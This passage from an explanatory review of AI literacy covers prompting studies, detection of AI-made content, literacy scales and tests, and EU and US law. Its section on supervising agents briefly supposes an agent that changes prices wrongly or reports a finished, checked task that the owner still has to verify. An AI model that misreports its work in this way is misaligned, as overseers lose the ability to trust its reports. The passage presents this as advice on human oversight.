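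Neither list of twelve includes knowledge of the subject a person is using AI for, and neither do Davy Ng's four aspects. One of the Notre Dame instructors described getting code from AI that didn't work, and said they could ask for what was missing only because they already knew about it.

### Is skill in prompting still needed?

The best-known prompting technique is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to reason step by step before answering. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* how much the technique's effect has changed. They gave models reasoning problems and either asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for only the final answer, or began the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words, leaving it no room to reason.

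Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 models. On 398 competition mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised its score by 16.0 percentage points compared with cutting off its written reasoning, but by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone. Written reasoning helped a great deal, but the model mostly produced it without being told to. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so telling these models to think step by step adds little.

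The wording of a request can still make a model's answer worse. Among 29 smaller models, those that varied in how often they reasoned scored lower on mathematics when the wording made them reason less. A user who insists on "just the answer" from such a model may get a less accurate answer.

Elaborate prompts can also backfire. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models school mathematics problems with strict rules, such as using only the information in the question. The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97%, compared with telling it only to think step by step. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come, and the rules stopped GPT-4o from subtracting that quarter a second time. The same rules lowered the newer GPT-5's score from 96.36% to 94.00% because they made it take the questions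 too literally. Khan worked alone, and GPT-4o's gain was four problems in a hundred, so the reversal needs confirming.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. The study tested five ways of prompting on 218 tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. The more elaborate prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, and sometimes made its results worse, but still helped the newer Qwen model substantially. The newer models, which include GPT-4o, are now well out of date. But the finding that a technique can work for one family and fail for another is a good reason not to put particular techniques in a school syllabus.

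All three studies used problems that already contained the information needed to solve them. The tenant's first question did not, and a chatbot cannot work out which country a flat is in unless something in the conversation reveals it. So prompting covers two skills. Knowing special phrases and formats is quickly becoming less useful, at least with the best models. Saying what you want, including the facts that matter, remains useful, and matters more when an AI agent will act on the instruction. Zhang and Magerko recommend prompts that are concise, logical and explicit.

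### Can people still detect AI-made content?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people generally do no better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human-made content, though they are better with voices than with images, and better with images than with text. Even with voices, people in a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mistook AI clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another study, people who had talked with GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. Both studies tested older systems, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot.

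*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) compares judging where a text came from with judging whether it is true. Participants recognised true AI-written texts as AI-written only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and false ones 58.6% of the time. They were much better at judging truth, with 65.8% accuracy on the true AI texts and 75.1% on the false ones. The texts came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and other falsehoods might have been harder to spot. Even so, a teacher with time for only one lesson should probably use it to teach students to check claims.

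Training may help somewhat. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) describes an experiment in which three kinds of training all made people better at spotting synthetic faces, but the faces came from StyleGAN, an older system. The paper itself studies a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious pictures together, and its title suggests that groups may, for now, do better than individuals. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target, because pictures become more realistic while people learn new clues. People may not notice when their clues stop working, since *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that they remember the fakes they caught but often don't notice the ones that fooled them.

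Machines may take over part of the task of detecting AI-generated content. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 AI models on portraits from two image generators, and one model, Claude Fable 5, detected every generated portrait. But the generators date from July 2025, and the leading models' judgements were less stable and less neutral than people's. Automatic detectors of AI-written text have a worse record. Zhang and Magerko describe them as often unreliable and prone to bias, and many universities discourage staff from using them.

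Zhang and Magerko's guideline is therefore better than the Swiss competency, but awareness alone can make people doubt everything, including genuine photographs. The tenant who asks for the original file has a way to settle the question that neither a trained eye nor general suspicion provides.

### A new literacy, a branch or a passing list

The argument for a new literacy is that people now produce things with AI, whereas older frameworks mostly treated them as recipients of its decisions. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* criticizes those frameworks for treating learners as users rather than co-creators and for neglecting copyright and academic integrity. Li and Zheng consider "generative literacy" necessary for meaningful learning wherever generative AI is used. Schools may also skip topics that have no separate heading in a framework, such as sources invented by AI.

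Zhang and Magerko call generative AI literacy a subfield of AI literacy, while Annapureddy and colleagues count basic AI literacy as one of the twelve competencies of generative AI literacy. The two views are compatible if the specialised ability builds on the basic one, though the Notre Dame course skipped basic AI literacy without obvious trouble. Librarians trace the ability back to information literacy. *Articulating generative AI information literacy competencies* matches generative AI competencies to a 2015 information literacy framework, and some academic librarians consider information literacy a prerequisite. As with Memarian and Doleck's review, a good match with broad headings proves little, but the tenant's case supports the librarians, since most of the checking was ordinary research.

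The worry that the list will become outdated is also reasonable. Detection and prompting distinguish it most clearly from older lists, and they have become outdated the most. In one guideline, Zhang and Magerko advise users to repeat information because chatbots have a short memory, which matters much less now that models can handle far longer texts. Another risk is teaching students only how to use the product. Gu and Ericson found that 22 of the 124 studies they reviewed treated AI purely as a tool, and that researchers had been much quicker to teach students to use generative AI than to question it.

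Generative AI literacy looks most like a branch of AI literacy that borrows heavily from information literacy. People will need to judge fluent text that may be false for as long as machines write. The list of competencies is unfinished. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of office workers, concludes that the competencies they need are still evolving and that current frameworks largely overlook a problem many of them face, whether to tell colleagues that they used AI. Both lists of twelve include an item on keeping up with the technology, so the other items were evidently expected to need revision.

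## Questionnaires and tests: what they measure and why they disagree

Researchers have built instruments to measure AI literacy because a list of competencies doesn't show how many people have them. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found sixteen instruments by June 2024, of which thirteen were self-report scales and three were performance tests.

Lintner judged the AI literacy scales by COSMIN, a set of criteria from medical research for assessing questionnaires. Most did well on measures calculated from a single survey, such as whether the questions form the expected factors and whether people answer them consistently. Few researchers had checked whether a person gets a similar score on another day, or whether scores rise after a course. COSMIN's most important check is to ask both experts and the people who will take the questionnaire whether its questions cover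 the ability. For about half the scales, nobody had asked the people who would take them. Lintner also couldn't compare the scales with a generally accepted measure of AI literacy, because none existed.

According to the table of factors in Lintner's review, the AILS, the twelve-statement scale by Wang and colleagues, has no factor for understanding how AI works, and another popular questionnaire has none for ethics. So two studies that both report low "AI literacy" in some group may have measured different things. The table doesn't fit Lintner's conclusion that virtually all the scales treat technical understanding, effects on society and ethics as essential.

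### What the questionnaires include

The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), which Laupichler and colleagues published in 2023, has no ethics factor. People rate themselves from 1 to 7 on 31 statements, which form three factors: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. For a film recommendation service, technical understanding would include knowing that it learns from what people watch, critical appraisal would include noticing that it keeps suggesting similar films, and practical application would include using it to find a good film.

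SNAIL, a scale meant for non-experts, seems too hard for many of them. Lintner counted 14 statements on which more than 15% of the original respondents gave themselves the lowest possible rating. When that many people choose the lowest rating, the scale can't be used to distinguish complete beginners from people who know a little.

*MAILS*, by Astrid Carolus, Carolin Wienrich and colleagues, has a wider scope. Its final version has 34 statements in four groups. The largest, with 18 statements, covers AI literacy in the usual sense, meaning using, understanding and detecting AI and knowing about its ethics. A separate group of four covers creating AI. The other two groups come from psychology and have six statements each. One covers people's belief that they can solve problems with AI and keep learning about it. The other covers managing one's emotions and "persuasion literacy", such as noticing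 that a shopping assistant keeps steering you towards the more expensive product. Each group can be used alone.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Six-Facet Artificial Intelligence Literacy Questionnaire (SFAILQ)*, criticise SNAIL for leaving out ethics and add two parts they think older scales lack: responsible use, which means not handing over to AI the work a person ought to do themselves, and self-development, which means continuing to learn. They surveyed 2,443 people in China aged 12 to 60. They count positive feelings about AI as part of AI literacy, and hold that people who avoid AI altogether can't be highly AI literate. Both choices are debatable, because a translator who has studied these systems closely and decided not to use them would score poorly, while a beginner who feels positive about AI could score quite well.

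Like the AILS, all these questionnaires rely on people's judgement of themselves.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

Hornberger and colleagues tried their test of thirty multiple-choice questions and one sorting task on 1,286 university students. Some questions need specialised knowledge, such as the difference between supervised learning, where the training examples come with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where they don't. Others are only about where people encounter AI in daily life.

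Besides the outdated questions about theorems and irony, this test has some whose answers are a matter of opinion. Bogart and colleagues borrowed its definition of "weak" and "strong" AI for their own version, and later had to discard two questions because the definition didn't match how people use the terms. One of their new questions has a similar problem. It asks which statement about generative AI is false, and the intended answer is that it has "a deep understanding of the content it generates". Many researchers would agree that this is false, but others would say it depends on what "deep" means.

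*GLAT* covers generative AI only. It began with 25 questions based on Davy Ng's four aspects, but five were dropped after a trial with 200 students because they didn't separate strong from weak students well enough. The remaining 20 had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 when another 355 students took them. In one question, students choose how a large language model produces text: by summarising web content, by predicting the next word from the words before it, by translating, or by filling in templates. In the first trial, 27% correctly chose prediction, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

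Another question in the test is outdated. The expected answer is that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately because its data may be out of date, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

GLAT worked well with 355 students, but a test can do much worse with a different group. In *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy*, Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave ten questions adapted from GLAT to 2,379,546 students at Chinese vocational schools. The average score was 3.0 out of 10. If each question had four options, as in the original test, random guessing would produce an average of 2.5.

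Guan and colleagues report a reliability (alpha) of 0.63, but this doesn't fit their other figures. The scores had a standard deviation of only 1.24, and the share of right answers ranged from 8% to 67% across the questions. By the formula for alpha, those figures allow a reliability of about 0.12 at most, which would mean that a student's result on one question barely predicted their result on another. The study found that students scored very slightly higher at schools that were better prepared for AI, but if reliability is that low, the scores are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about schools or students.

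### AICOS and the difficulty of a question

Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, wanted a test for adults in general. They collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, and gave those to 514 German speakers. They kept 51, which cover applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, as well as ethics and generative AI. For generative AI they wrote their own questions, following the twelve competencies of Annapureddy and colleagues. Participants promised not to look anything up, and a script recorded when they left the browser tab.

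The selection relied mainly on item response theory, which puts people's ability and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In the version that Markus and colleagues chose, the chance of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average. b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker people, and c is the chance of getting it right by guessing. One question, "What is a 'prompt'?", has a = 1.00, b = −1.45 and c = 0. An average person's chance of answering it correctly is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.45)), or 81%. The chance is 61% for someone at −1 and 92% for someone at +1, so the question separates them well.

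The hardest question has a = 0.81, b = 3.34 and c = 0.23. The same three people have a 25%, 28% and 33% chance of answering it correctly. The question is useful for identifying experts but nearly useless for distinguishing among other people.

As expected, people with a computer science background did better than others, and scores correlated with education (0.31) and with results on a short quiz on technical knowledge (0.42). But the test takes about 22 minutes, which is long for a survey. Markus and colleagues first proposed an 18-question version. In 2026 they published a different short form, AICOS-S, with 12 questions and results from 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median score was 8. A score of 4 marks roughly the bottom 15% and a score of 11 roughly the top 15%. A personnel department in Germany could use these figures to compare an applicant with other adults, but not to determine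 how many right answers a job requires.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews this and other recent instruments, including a 26-question test that Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026) gave to 800 adult internet users in Israel. The test covers factual, procedural and epistemic knowledge in each of three areas: the technology, its users and society. Epistemic knowledge concerns how people should interpret information from AI and what makes it believable. It includes knowing, for instance, that a confident tone is not evidence that an answer is true.

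People with more epistemic knowledge, and more knowledge about AI and society, trusted generative AI less. Learning about AI may make people warier, or wary people may read more about it. The finding fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' questionnaire, which counts positive feelings about AI towards literacy. Trust and positive feelings aren't the same, but they probably often go together, so the same person could score high on one instrument and low on the other.

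### Self-ratings hardly track test scores

Researchers can check a questionnaire by giving the same people a test. Verí pooled three studies that report a correlation between total scores on a questionnaire and a test. In 2024, Koch and colleagues compared *MAILS* with Hornberger's test. Markus and colleagues compared a ten-statement version of *MAILS* with AICOS, and later with AICOS-S.

The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05. A single figure from all three needs a fair way to weight them, because the largest study had almost eighteen times as many people as the smallest. Verí first converted each correlation r to a "Fisher z":

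z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Correlations can't go beyond 1 or −1, which makes the errors in them lopsided. The errors in z are close to symmetrical, and their variance is about 1/(N − 3), where N is the number of people. Each study's weight is one divided by that variance, or N − 3. (Verí's method also allows for real differences between studies, but here the estimate of those differences came out at about zero, so it leaves the weights alone.)

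| Test compared with *MAILS* | People (N) | r | z | Weight (N − 3) | z × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornberger's test | 120 | 0.21 | 0.21317 | 117 | 24.9 |
| AICOS | 514 | 0.04 | 0.04002 | 511 | 20.5 |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 | 0.05 | 0.05004 | 2,128 | 106.5 |
| Total | 2,765 | | | 2,756 | 151.9 |

Dividing 151.9 by 2,756 gives a z of 0.055, which converts back to a correlation of 0.055. The square of the correlation, about 0.3%, is the share of the differences in one score that goes with differences in the other. For practical purposes, a person's self-rating does not predict how they will do on the test.

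For comparison, AICOS correlated at 0.58 with a set of twelve questions from two other tests. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the twelve questions came from AICOS's own starting pool, and Markus and colleagues picked ones whose content other AICOS questions already covered. Still, even two tests that overlap only partly should correlate far more strongly than 0.055.

The pooled estimate depends mostly on the largest study, which has 77% of the weight (2,128 of 2,756 units). All three studies come from one research programme and use *MAILS* with German speakers, so they don't show how SNAIL or the AILS would perform. Three studies are also too few for a precise estimate, and Verí's 95% interval runs from −0.047 to 0.156. Without the largest study, the estimate rises to 0.107 and the interval widens to −0.747 to 0.828, which excludes very little.

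The largest study also reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large 11% of the time. With 2,131 people, the p-value should be about 0.02. Verí points this out but keeps the reported correlation because the article doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Possibly only some of the people completed both instruments. If about 1,020 did, the p-value would be right, and the calculation above would give 0.058 instead of 0.055. The error, if it is one, hardly affects the pooled figure, but it is a reason to treat the study with some care.

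Outside this programme, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared four parts of a questionnaire with three parts of a test in a 2026 study of 288 teachers. The twelve correlations were between 0.07 and 0.24, which suggests a weak connection, slightly stronger than in the German studies. Verí left them out of the main calculation because they compare parts, not totals. Verí's search also found other possible comparisons, including one among professionals, but the review doesn't include their figures.

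### Why the two disagree

Inconsistent answers make any correlation look smaller, but they can't explain one as low as 0.04. The alphas were 0.77 for the short *MAILS* and 0.83 for AICOS. The highest correlation one would expect between two instruments with these alphas is the square root of their product, about 0.8. Correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.04 to 0.05.

The correlation between self-ratings and test scores falls when people misjudge themselves by different amounts. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower it. If everyone rated themselves two points too high, the order of the ratings and the correlation would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the teachers they studied misjudged themselves in different ways: some overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves, and some were about right.

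People probably also compare themselves with different groups. A programmer who works with machine learning engineers may give herself a 4, while a receptionist who is the only person in his office to have tried a chatbot may give himself an 8. Both could be giving honest and accurate ratings of where they stand among their colleagues.

Markus and colleagues instead argue that the questionnaire and the test measure separate constructs. They predicted the low correlation, citing consumer research in which people's actual and perceived knowledge were often barely related, so they count the 0.04 as evidence that AICOS works. This is reasonable for AICOS, but it casts doubt on *MAILS*. AICOS took five of its six parts from the model behind *MAILS*, and Carolus and Wienrich worked on both instruments. The same headings, such as understanding AI and detecting AI, therefore label two sets of scores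 that are almost uncorrelated, and at most one set can measure the ability that the headings describe.

MAILS can be useful even if it measures confidence. A company can find out which employees are nervous about a new system by asking them, but not by testing their knowledge. But studies that use self-ratings to show what AI literacy leads to, or what improves it, may be about confidence instead. The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that AILS scores are related to digital literacy. None of the studies that Verí pooled tested digital literacy, so they can't show whether it is a prerequisite for AI literacy or separate from it.

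The remaining possibility is that the questionnaires measure something real that the tests miss. AICOS and GLAT measure knowledge, and a person can be good at using chatbots without knowing what a token is. Comparing how well each score predicts performance on a real task would test this.

*GLAT* includes such a comparison. Its 83 participants, all students in medicine, nursing or other health fields, took GLAT, rated their own ability with ChatGPT, and did a short test of how well they read charts. Then they studied charts showing how two nurses had divided their time in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about the charts and answered six questions. They did this once alone and once with new data and help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o.

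The researchers then estimated how strongly each measure predicted the score with the chatbot, holding the others constant. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task, a result that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Students who rated their own ChatGPT skills one standard deviation higher scored 0.16 standard deviations lower, though this could be chance. Skill at reading charts was the strongest predictor, at 0.32. This fits the earlier point that knowing the subject is a large part of using AI well, and that most definitions of AI literacy leave it out.

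So the questionnaire was not detecting a practical skill that the test had missed, at least in this study. But the knowledge test wasn't a strong predictor either.

Bogart and colleagues encountered the limits of knowledge tests in their US Navy robotics programme. The second group of thirteen trainees took six modules on using AI, with topics such as data quality and how to notice that a system has failed. Their scores rose clearly on quizzes about the modules, but not on the revised version of Hornberger's test. Afterwards they competed with five other service members on tasks closer to the job. In one, they drove a robot around an enclosure, chose and labelled pictures from its camera, and trained a program to recognise objects such as footballs. In another, they took photographs to train a patrol robot to detect intruders. They also explained their choices in writing.

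The competition included a multiple-choice test about situations at work. In one question, a model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and the engineers' reports contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The right answer is that the model may not learn useful patterns because the labels in its training data are inconsistent. Test-takers can answer this without knowing the term "supervised learning" if they understand why inconsistent labels are a problem.

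This test had a correlation of 0.61 with the object-recognition task and 0.70 with the written explanations, compared with 0.43 and 0.24 for the revised knowledge test. On the photography task, the knowledge test had the higher correlation, 0.51 against 0.39. All these figures come from only ten people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the 0.70 does. Bogart and colleagues also don't know whether their questions worked better because they were set in the Navy or because they called for judgement. If the setting was the reason, every occupation would need its own test.

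Some self-reports may do better than *MAILS*. Verí describes a thirteen-statement scale by Lau and colleagues (2026) about critical thinking while using AI, including whether people verify its answers. In a fact-checking task with a GPT chatbot, people with higher scores judged more accurately whether claims were true. People can probably report how often they check an answer more easily than how well they check it. A school with time only for a questionnaire would do better to ask pupils what they do.

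### Supervising AI agents

None of the instruments above tests whether a person can keep control of an AI agent. Verí rated how well twenty instruments cover four areas: knowledge and use of AI, checking what it claims, relying on it to the right degree, and controlling agents that use tools. On controlling agents, Verí rated seventeen "none" and one "weak", because it has a single statement about customising an agent. The two rated "partial" were Bogart and colleagues' workplace tasks and a set of measures of how teams of people and AI agents behave in a game. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Verí may have missed some instruments.

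Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to raise all prices by 5%. The owner has to decide what the agent may access, which should include the price list but not the customers' accounts. If a supplier announces a large discount halfway through, the plan no longer makes sense, and the owner needs to notice and stop the agent. If the agent has already changed some prices wrongly, the owner must choose between correcting them one by one and restoring the morning's version. If another agent is rewriting the product descriptions at the same time, somebody has to make sure the two don't overwrite each other's work.

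When the agent reports that it has finished and checked everything, the owner should open the shop and look. It also helps to have a person or another agent review the result without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so that they don't simply follow it. The owner should know which checks failed or were never run.

Verí found no validated instrument that tests all these skills in one person. An owner with full marks on AICOS might be bad at all of them, while another might be good at them after years of managing staff, without being able to explain how a language model works.

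These skills may not form a single ability. Verí based the list partly on a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents. Developers already work with saved versions, permissions and reviews, and the list reflects their habits. A nurse or a travel agent might need a different list. Only data from many people doing such tasks could show whether someone who is careful about permissions is also good at recovering from mistakes.

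Verí suggests giving people scenarios in which one fact changes partway through and asking what they would do. Having them use an agent in a closed test environment would be better still, because its records would show what access they granted, whether they went back to an earlier version, and whether they checked the final report. Verí also proposes that a strong result in one area shouldn't make up for a serious failure in another. Someone who let an agent change files it only needed to read would fail, however much they knew about AI. That seems sensible for a job with real risks, but nobody has tested whether it would select better people than a total score would.

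## AI literacy in law: the EU AI Act and a US bill

Researchers can't yet measure AI literacy well or say how much of it is enough, but since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has required organisations in the European Union to address the AI literacy of their staff. The Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. A US bill of 2023 and a US government framework of 2026 define AI literacy differently.

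### Whose skills, and for what purpose

Article 3(56) of the EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow "providers, deployers and affected persons" to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's opening chapter verbatim, including this definition.

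A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a start-up sells a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the start-up is the provider and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The patients are presumably affected persons, though the Act doesn't define that term.

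The definition fits some of these groups better than others. A patient can't make an informed deployment of a program she has never seen, so only the part about awareness applies to her. The hospital does deploy the program, but it can understand it only through its employees, whom the definition doesn't mention.

The AI literacy a person needs also depends on their "rights and obligations" under the Act. Long and Magerko listed the same seventeen competencies for everybody, whereas under the Act a developer, a hospital manager and a patient need different things. This variation is sensible, but it leaves the definition without a list of what to teach or test. An informed deployment might include checking an AI system's answer or deciding not to use AI at all, but the definition mentions neither of these, nor digital literacy.

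### The original duty and the Commission's guidance

Article 4 sets a duty based on this definition. *AI literacy*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the original wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems for them, such as contractors. Organisations had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the system, and on whom. Patients are therefore a reason to train staff under Article 4, but the article doesn't require anyone to teach patients.

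The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, published questions and answers about the AI literacy duty on 7 May 2025. According to National Law Review's summary, an organisation should make sure its people understand in general terms what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses, and what the opportunities and dangers are. It should also consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, and how risky its AI systems are.

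AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, republished the Commission's answers. The Commission explains that organisations with high-risk systems might need additional measures. In many cases, just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". This is the guidance's most concrete statement about what falls short, though the Commission qualified it with "might".

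### "Sufficient" for a hospital clerk

Suppose a clerk at an emergency department types in each patient's age and complaint, and a triage program suggests an urgency rating from 1 to 5. The clerk can override the rating by calling a nurse.

The factors in Article 4 give some idea of what this clerk should learn. She has used booking software for years, so she doesn't need help with the screen. From experience, she can tell when people look worse than they claim to feel. In this setting, a wrong ranking can kill somebody. The patients include small children, confused elderly people and people who speak little of the local language, and the program uses only what she types. If a man with chest pain can only manage to say "tired", she should expect the program to rank him too low.

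A sufficient level would probably include knowing that the ranking is a suggestion, which patients the program tends to rank wrongly, when to call the nurse, and what to do when the system fails. It wouldn't include the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. A clerk could do badly on AICOS, the knowledge test for adults, and still use the program well, and an hour on the history of AI might not make her any better at it. The best test would be to give her practice patients, some of whom the program ranks wrongly, and see whether she notices. Neither Article 4 nor the Commission's questions, as summarised above, call for such a test.

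The Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and sets separate training requirements for organisations that use such systems. But in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is probably the only part of the Act that requires the hospital to train the clerk.

### From "ensure" to "support"

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this duty from organisations. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would instead have required the Commission and the member states to "encourage" providers and deployers to train their people, so an organisation that offered no training would not have broken Article 4.

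Parliament and the member states didn't accept this. They reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 4 with new text, which is still in force as of December 2026.

| | From February 2025 | Commission's proposal | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
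| Who must act | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure AI literacy, to their best extent | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Required level | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient", but only as something to encourage | No specific level for any individual |

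The lawmakers kept the duty and dropped the standard, although the Commission had wanted the opposite. The Commission and member states must now help organisations comply, especially smaller ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The regulation suggests that the authorities draw on DigComp and on the framework for schools that the Commission wrote with the OECD, so a list written for pupils may influence how organisations meet a duty about employees.

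If the clerk takes a decent course but still accepts every ranking, her hospital has most likely complied with the new text. Under the old text, someone could have asked whether her AI literacy was sufficient and whether the hospital had done its best to make it so. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old text also only required the hospital to try.

On its page *AI literacy*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that under the new text organisations need to consider who uses which system and with what risks, choose training to match, and update it. They don't need a certificate, a standard course or an "AI officer". The regulator recommends keeping records of the training, because a court or authority could see a lack of AI literacy as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it causes harm. The page has two lists of recommended steps, one apparently left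 over from before the amendment. The steps are the same in both, so employers in Germany who already follow them have little reason to change anything.

The minimum an employer must do is much less clear. An employer who does nothing is in breach, but one who emails everyone a link to a free course has arguably supported the development of AI literacy, though the Commission said in 2025 that reading the instructions might not be enough, which suggests otherwise. The Commission's practical examples could settle much of this.

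### Was it right to weaken the duty?

The Commission gave three main reasons for its proposal: a single solution doesn't suit every organisation, the duty burdens small firms, and AI literacy should be a priority for companies whether or not the law requires it.

The Commission's complaint about a single solution is weak, because the original Article 4 required each organisation to adapt its measures to its own people and systems. The Bundesnetzagentur defends the absence of fixed formats, arguing that no one solution fits all. Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission makes nearly the opposite objection, that the obligation is "unspecified". The final regulation dropped both the phrase about one size fitting all and the claim that the duty was ineffective. There could hardly have been good evidence that it was ineffective, because it had applied for less than ten months when the Commission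 made its proposal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* reports that national authorities were not due to start enforcing it until 3 August 2026. The new text arrived a week before that date, so the old one was never regularly enforced.

The burden on small firms is a better argument. A bakery that used a chatbot to write photo captions had the same duty as a bank, had to work out for itself what "sufficient" meant, and could be sanctioned if it got this wrong. But it is hard to tell how heavy the burden was. The Commission refers to data but gives no figure for AI literacy, and its estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million cover all the changes in the proposal. It did no formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

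Companies should train people anyway, but dropping the duty for that reason overlooks the interests of the people their staff serve. A hospital gains if its clerk gets through the queue faster, while a patient with chest pain, who has no say in the clerk's training, gains if the clerk stops to question the ranking.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping the duty on organisations. They argued in a joint opinion that any new task for the Commission or the member states should "complement, not replace" the responsibility of those who build and use the systems (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The final text follows their advice on who must act. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the result as a pragmatic adjustment,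 although AI Campus offers AI courses and so benefits when employers have to train people.

There is a stronger argument for the new wording than those the Commission made. A duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy assumes that somebody can tell whether a person has reached it. The usual questionnaires can't show this, because people's ratings of themselves barely correlate with their test scores. A regulator would have had to judge compliance by looking at the training anyway.

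That reason works for the bakery but is a poor one for the hospital, because practice cases can show whether a clerk spots a bad ranking, even if no general test of AI literacy could. The lawmakers could have dropped the required level for ordinary uses and kept it for high-risk ones. They did keep separate training rules for high-risk systems but postponed many of them, and the EDPB and EDPS had objected to that delay too.

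### The US bill of 2023

In the United States, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, and Larry Bucshon, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act in the House of Representatives on 14 December 2023. It would have amended the Digital Equity Act of 2021, which funds projects to help people get online and use digital technology.

*H. R. 6791 (AI Literacy Act of 2023)* (AGORA, 2023) would have made AI literacy a subset of digital literacy in law. The 2021 law defines digital literacy as the skills of using technology to find, evaluate, organise, create and communicate information. Section 3 of the bill would have added "including the skills associated with artificial intelligence literacy" to the end of that definition.

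The bill also defined AI literacy separately, as the skills associated with the ability to "comprehend" AI's basic principles, concepts and applications, as well as its implications, limitations and ethical considerations. This definition is about understanding, so it fits awkwardly with the 2021 law's definition of digital literacy, which lists things people do with information. Someone who reads a book about AI but never uses a computer could meet the definition of AI literacy, but would have only one part of digital literacy. In the bill's introductory findings, which have no legal effect, AI literacy includes recognising when a system uses AI. The findings also treat the two literacies as separate, predicting that AI literacy will become as important as digital literacy.

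The bill made AI literacy part of digital literacy because of funding. The Digital Equity Act had a competitive grant programme worth $1.25 billion (Education Week, 2023), and the bill would have made clear that schools, colleges, libraries and non-profit organisations could spend those grants on AI literacy, for example by training teachers or equipping school labs. Blunt Rochester spoke of putting AI literacy "at the heart of our digital literacy program". If the grants had been for science education, the sponsors could just as easily have put AI literacy under science. The bill is therefore a clear example of AI literacy being treated as part of digital literacy, but it is not evidence that the two abilities belong together.

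The bill did not get past committee. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act of 2023* (2023) lists the bill's last action as a referral to the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology on 15 December 2023, one day after its introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so its proposed addition to the legal definition of digital literacy did not become law.

### What the Department of Labor asks of workers

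On 13 February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent an AI literacy framework to state workforce agencies, job centres, community colleges and other training providers. The guidance is voluntary, and the department plans to update it regularly.

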